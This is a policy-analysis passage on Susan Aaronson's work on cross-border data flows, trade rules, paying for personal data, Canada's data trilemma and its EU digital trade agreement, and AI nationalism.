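Meanwhile, the United States restricted data transfers directly through a Justice Department rule that followed an executive order of February 2024. The rule, in force since April 2025, bars bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data to buyers linked to China, Russia, Iran and three other countries. It covers health data on more than 10,000 people and human genomes from more than 100. It applies even if the seller has removed the names or encrypted the data, so American officials now share Aaronson's doubts about "allegedly anonymized" data. Maciel groups the order with Russian and Chinese laws that make local storage the default, but that goes too far because an American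 clinic can still send the same records to Canada under the rule.

Aaronson examined the reversal in *A Difficult Balance*. According to its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, it covers the shock to American trading partners and how the government came to see free data flows as a security risk. Chander (2026) is more critical of such restrictions in *The National Security Internet*. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, although the company had offered to keep Americans' data on American servers. Chander calls this "data localization squared" because both the servers and their owner must be local. Chander argues that such barriers are costly and invite retaliation, while foreign spies can still hack or buy the data. Aaronson made a similar argument in 2020, and the United States still had no general privacy law when the Justice Department's rule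 took effect.

By September 2026 the concern had spread from personal data to data that companies produce specifically for AI. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that the US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China but ignores American firms that build training data for Chinese laboratories, and that existing law is enough to stop them. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* repeats a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Representative Michael McCaul has warned such firms to stop working for China if they want government contracts. In reply, *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, points out that one such firm earned only about 2 percent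 of its second-quarter revenue in China. Scale AI, one of the industry's largest companies, says that it does not sell to Chinese laboratories.

These sales are plainly trade. The data need not describe any identifiable person, so privacy is no reason to stop the sales. Scale's reason, given by Fenkell (2026) in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, is that they help China to narrow the American lead in AI. That lead has military uses, but it is also a commercial advantage, and under the CPTPP's test a government may not restrict data merely to protect its own industry. In 2018 Aaronson accused the United States of using free-trade rules to protect its advantage in AI, and the proposed ban would protect the same advantage by restricting trade.

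## From the recommendations to "Data Is Different"

On the last page of the essay, Aaronson discusses what smaller and developing countries could do. She writes that most developing countries supply personal data but lack the expertise to do much with it, so she suggests that they charge for it. She advises Canada to coordinate its trade policy and AI strategy, and she announces a further paper on regulating data according to its type.

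### Payment for data

Aaronson calls the payments "rents", economists' term for income from owning something scarce rather than from producing anything. She expects developing countries with large populations to have the most leverage, but doesn't explain why. Presumably a company can leave a small country that demands payment, but if it left a country of 200 million people it would lose many customers as well as their data. If the money stayed in the country and helped build a data industry, the country's comparative advantage might change.

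But a company will leave if the price exceeds what the country is worth to it, and internet companies earn much less from people in poor countries. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook took in about $27 per user in the United States and Canada, but less than $3 per user in Asia, Africa or Latin America. A developer that wants only training data can often find a substitute elsewhere, or copy web pages without asking.

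Aaronson also leaves unclear who would get the money. She cites *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed small payments to the individuals who supply data. But she writes of rules that require companies to pay "them", which seems to mean the states. The difference matters to citizens, as Zimbabwe's agreement with CloudWalk showed.

*Data Is Different* reports two arguments for paying individuals for their data. One treats data as labour. People who pick out street numbers to prove to Google that they are human are also training its image recognition system without pay. Like workers in the early industrial age, they have no power to bargain alone. Lanier and four co-authors therefore proposed a "data labor union", which would negotiate fees and certify the quality of its members' data. Its bargaining power would come from the size of its membership,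 as a populous country's would from its population.

The other argument treats personal data as property. Companies would have to pay for permission to collect and use the data, and would probably stop offering free services. Dan Breznitz, an innovation scholar, adds that a company that had paid for data would have a reason to keep them accurate and store them carefully. Aaronson says this idea underpins the GDPR, but that is doubtful, because the GDPR treats data protection as a fundamental right and has no provision giving people ownership of their data.

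The law professor Lisa Austin objects to the language of ownership. She argues that it makes data sound like a natural resource, where "economic prosperity requires its extraction and processing". Privacy then becomes one ownership claim to be balanced against those of the companies that do the extracting. A patient who objects to the sale of her records would be treated like a landowner holding out against a mine, as if the dispute were about the price, when she may not want anyone to have the records at any price.

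Aaronson accepts part of this. She thinks all these analogies miss that personal data are a by-product of "simply living". She keeps the comparison with labour, but for a different purpose. Industrial countries once feared they would compete by letting working conditions worsen, so they set up the International Labour Organization to agree on common standards. She suggests that internet users may come to demand a similar body for data.

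Aaronson hardly returns to payment in her recommendations. She wants each country to decide who may earn money from data, and says in her conclusion that governments may compromise more readily if their citizens receive funds for their data, but she doesn't propose a way to collect the money. By 2021 she was arguing against governments that call their data "sovereign". That position is hard to reconcile with charging for data, because a government can only charge companies if it can withhold the data from those that refuse to pay.

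No government appears to have made companies pay for its citizens' personal data. India has come closest, with a proposal about copyrighted works. In December 2025 its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper on compulsory licences for AI training. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) explains that developers could train on any lawfully obtained copyrighted work, and authors could not opt out. A new central body would collect royalties linked to the developers' revenue and pay authors who had registered their works. Developers would owe nothing until they commercialized their systems, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT releases working paper on copyright and AI, proposes hybrid licensing model*. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) notes that the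 committee behind the working paper rejected both the free use that large technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators preferred.

As in Aaronson's idea, a populous developing country would use its law to make AI companies pay. But the money would go to copyright holders, so a patient whose records helped to train a medical model would get nothing. India also would not threaten to withhold anything, because the licence guarantees access.

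The plan has since stalled. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court issued an interim order in the news agency ANI's suit against OpenAI. In *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Thyagarajan reports the court's holding that developing language models would become unviable if training required licences from many sources, and reads it as a disagreement with the working paper. The court's reasoning is a better argument against separate licences than against the single licence the committee proposed. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, but by October it had fallen silent and the paper did not exist, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

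The United Nations is still discussing principles. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, writes in a July 2026 article, *Data is the new natural resource. Who decides how it's used?*, that the rules on who controls data and who benefits "are still being written". UNCTAD supports a working group of 27 government representatives and 27 members from universities, business and civil society, which will contribute to a report to the General Assembly. The article describes no payment scheme.

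One track of the group's work is about sharing the benefits of data. In *Considerations of Sharing the Benefits of Data*, Gurumurthy (2025), a member of the group, argues for governing data as a resource. South Centre's *SC Input to UN CSTD WG on Data Governance Track 3* (2026) is about how more of the benefits could reach the people and countries of the Global South. Austin warned against talking about data as a natural resource, and a UN official quoted by UNCTAD prefers to compare data to soil, which a society has to keep healthy.

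### Canada's trade and AI strategies

Canada had had a national AI strategy since 2017, and its trade negotiators were discussing rules that could limit how it regulated AI. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had worried that AI was leading to places "where maybe the computer can't justify the decision", and hoped that Canada's charter of rights would help guide the technology. If negotiators promised never to demand a company's algorithm, a later government might find it harder to act on that concern. Joining the AI and trade strategies would mean settling such questions before signing an agreement. Aaronson also wanted Canada to use trade agreements to build larger pools of data, while assuring Canadians that their personal data, anonymized or not, were safe.

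Canada signed two trade agreements, the CPTPP and the USMCA, in 2018 without first replacing its privacy law for businesses, which dated from 2000. A bill to replace that law and regulate AI died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

In 2019 Aaronson and Leblond described Canada's problem as a "data trilemma". They argue that a country can have only two of three things: data that flow freely across borders, an environment that people trust, and a national data protection regime. If Canada writes its own strict privacy law but lets data go anywhere, a patient's records may end up in a country with weak protection, and she may stop agreeing to share them. Canada could win back her trust by restricting transfers, but then data would no longer flow freely. Or it could agree on common protections with its partners and give up writing its rules alone.

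They recommend that Canada form a "single data area" with the European Union, Japan and the United States, under an international data standards board. Personal and other data would move freely within the area, and shared standards would protect people, firms and governments from harm at every stage from collection to sale.

The trilemma is less strict than it sounds. The EU has its own regime and lets personal data flow to countries whose protection it considers adequate. Aaronson counts 15 of them as of 2024. Canada has had this status since 2001 for data held by its businesses. The EU therefore gets a good deal of all three, but Canada lacks the large market that makes this possible.

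The United States would be the hardest partner to fit into a single data area because it has no general privacy law. The Balsillie School brief *Canadian Data Protection and Cybersecurity* (January 2026) urges Canada to restrict data flows to the United States because weak American protection threatens Canadian sovereignty and security. It describes the problem much as Aaronson and Leblond do, but it would give up free data flows, whereas they would give up purely national rules. Canada would have to defend the restrictions under the USMCA.

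Canada has now gone some way towards their proposal by negotiating a Digital Trade Agreement with the European Union. The two launched negotiations on March 5, 2026, and announced their conclusion at a summit in Montreal on October 30. The European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026) describes a framework for "trusted cross-border data flows" that prevents unjustified restrictions, and mentions rules on electronic contracts, signatures and invoices, spam and consumer fraud. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* lists areas in which Canada keeps its ability to regulate, including privacy, public-sector data, culture, cybersecurity and national security, but does not mention AI.

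The governments have not published the text. Lawyers are still checking it, and the agreement then has to be translated, signed and approved. In *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, says he does not expect to see the text for months. He thinks the agreement will follow the model of the EU's agreement with Singapore, which took effect in February 2026. That agreement bans data localization and the forced disclosure of source code, but does not cover information that governments hold. The EU also told its negotiators that its rules on personal data were not negotiable.

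If Geist is right, Canada has accepted a European model. The Canadian government consulted on its own model agreement in 2022 but never published one. The new agreement is narrower than a single data area, because it leaves out Japan and the United States, and neither government's announcement describes a joint standards board. Whether it brings Canada's trade and AI policies together, as Aaronson advised, will depend largely on what the source code clause lets regulators see.

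### Rules by kind of data

In the essay's last sentence, Aaronson announces a CIGI paper on how Canada might regulate data by "the variant of data" and not just by type of service. The GATS works by type of service, so a hospital scan may come under a country's commitments on health, insurance or computer services, depending on which company handles it. If the rules were based on the kind of data, the scan would count as personal data whichever company handled it.

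*Data Is Different*, which CIGI published seven months later, is probably that paper, although Aaronson does not say so. It addresses all governments, not just Canada's, and covers only personal and public data. The omission of proprietary data is a serious gap for AI. Aaronson (2024) explains in *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* that language models draw mainly on the developer's own data, which she counts as proprietary, and on text scraped from the web.

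The paper gives only brief rules, even for the two kinds of data it covers. Public data should be open, and personal data should be adequately protected, with people having more control over it. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub now lists six kinds of data, adding satellite data and communication between machines, but listing more kinds does not establish rules for them.

Much of the paper argues that data flows differ from other trade, in six ways:

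1. Suppliers and customers need not be in the same place.
2. Data move so often, and are so hard to locate, that officials may not know what is an import or whose law applies.
3. Many data are public goods, so restricting them reduces access to information and can slow growth and innovation.
4. The trade takes place on a shared platform, the internet, and firms, users and governments do not all have the same responsibility for keeping it stable.
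5. Much of the data is personal, and the people it comes from do not control it.
6. Most types of data flow involve no transaction.

Some of these differences are smaller than Aaronson suggests. Long before the web, an insurer could sell a policy by telephone to a customer abroad, and the GATS covers services supplied that way. Economists usually call something a public good only if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and nobody can be shut out. Data meet the first condition, but a company can shut people out with a password.

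The fifth difference matters most. The buyer and seller of steel have both agreed to the sale, but a company that sells a database of patients usually hasn't asked the patients, who have the most to lose. A treaty that only removes barriers between buyer and seller does nothing for those patients.

### The five steps

Aaronson first wants every country to write a national data plan that settles who owns, controls and may earn money from data. She had already given Canada this advice. CIGI counted only two countries with such a plan in 2018, although 107 had data protection laws. Second, she wants to give people more control over their data. Governments would meet to make their protections compatible, and would run a website where the public could suggest ideas.

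The third step, clearer rules and exceptions at the WTO, develops a request in the essay. In April Aaronson wanted governments to know when they could protect people from algorithms, but by November she was more worried that they would restrict data too often, especially in the name of security. She would clarify the security exceptions first, and she warns that government demands for a way into encrypted messages would undermine trust.

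Her fourth step, which is not in the essay, is to agree on which practices to ban because they distort trade. She discusses censorship, filtering and internet shutdowns, which no trade agreement on data flows mentioned at the time. India shut down the internet 54 times in 2017, more than any other country, and she cites an estimate that its shutdowns cost about US$3 billion from 2012 to 2017. A ban would be hard to negotiate because a government that censors can usually say it is protecting public morals or public order. Much would depend on the outcome of the third step.

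The fifth step is also new. Aaronson wants a government that retaliates against another's distortion of data flows to respond proportionately, without tariffs, quotas or malware. Leblond suggested to her that the response should penalize the practice without penalizing the people whose data are at stake. But the WTO already limits retaliation to the level of the harm, and a country that wins a dispute there usually retaliates with tariffs. Aaronson does not explain what would make the losing government comply if tariffs were ruled out.

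She also repeats the essay's mistake about binding rules on data flows, this time naming the CPTPP and the USMCA as the only trade agreements that have them.

Aaronson published the argument twice more, in a 2019 article and a 2021 book chapter. *Data is different, and that's why the world needs a new approach* (Aaronson, 2019) claims in its abstract to be the first article to explain both what is unique about data and why the trade system fails to deal with it. The claim is bold, since Ciuriak had made some of the same points in early 2018. The publisher first printed the wrong version of the article and later replaced it, so copies may differ. In the book chapter, Aaronson lists seven differences instead of six because she splits the first in two.

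### Slow progress and AI nationalism

Six years after *Data Is Different*, Aaronson thought governments had made little progress on international rules. Her research hub had studied 68 countries and the European Union from 2019 to 2022. Most of them protected particular kinds of data, such as personal data, but had barely begun to build institutions that could enforce the rules. She found data governance and AI governance "disconnected". The American executive order on AI of October 2023 used "data" 76 times, but contained little on how to govern data beyond protecting personal data and intellectual property. China had done the most to link the two, by requiring developers of generative AI to use lawful sources and get consent for personal data.

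She also listed the EU's AI Act among the efforts with relatively little about data. This understates the Act's coverage, since it requires developers of high-risk systems to give information on how they obtained, labelled and processed their data, as she acknowledged in 2025. She warned that without shared rules developers would struggle to build accurate and representative data sets, and that people might eventually lose trust in AI and turn to other methods, though so far they have kept using it.

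Meanwhile, governments were competing more openly over AI. Aaronson (2024) examined this competition in a CIGI paper that September, which she developed into a 2025 article in the *Journal of World Trade*. She prefers the term "AI nationalism" to "AI sovereignty", which others use, because the policies favour a country's own industry. Some are also "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies, benefiting one country at the expense of others.

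Her main example is the United States, which has restricted China's access to advanced chips, investment and Americans' personal data. She can't think of another case in which one country denied a rival so many of a product's components. She doubts that the data restrictions will work, and would rather stop companies from selling data for any purpose they did not state when they collected it. She also applies the essay's premise about varied data to China, arguing that American developers need Chinese data to make their own systems accurate.

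The evidence that such policies backfire is mixed. Aaronson cites a World Bank study in which American export controls reduced innovation in both countries, but findings from other research on trade and innovation differ. She describes her cases as "selective, descriptive and incomplete" and notes that most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies.

She had also become more pessimistic about developing countries. In 2018 she hoped that the populous ones would collect rents for their data, but in 2025 she described developing countries as paying rents for AI services to the countries that specialize in them. That year she also warned against regulation that benefits local AI companies at the expense of foreign competitors. A charge for personal data would avoid that objection only if domestic companies had to pay it too.
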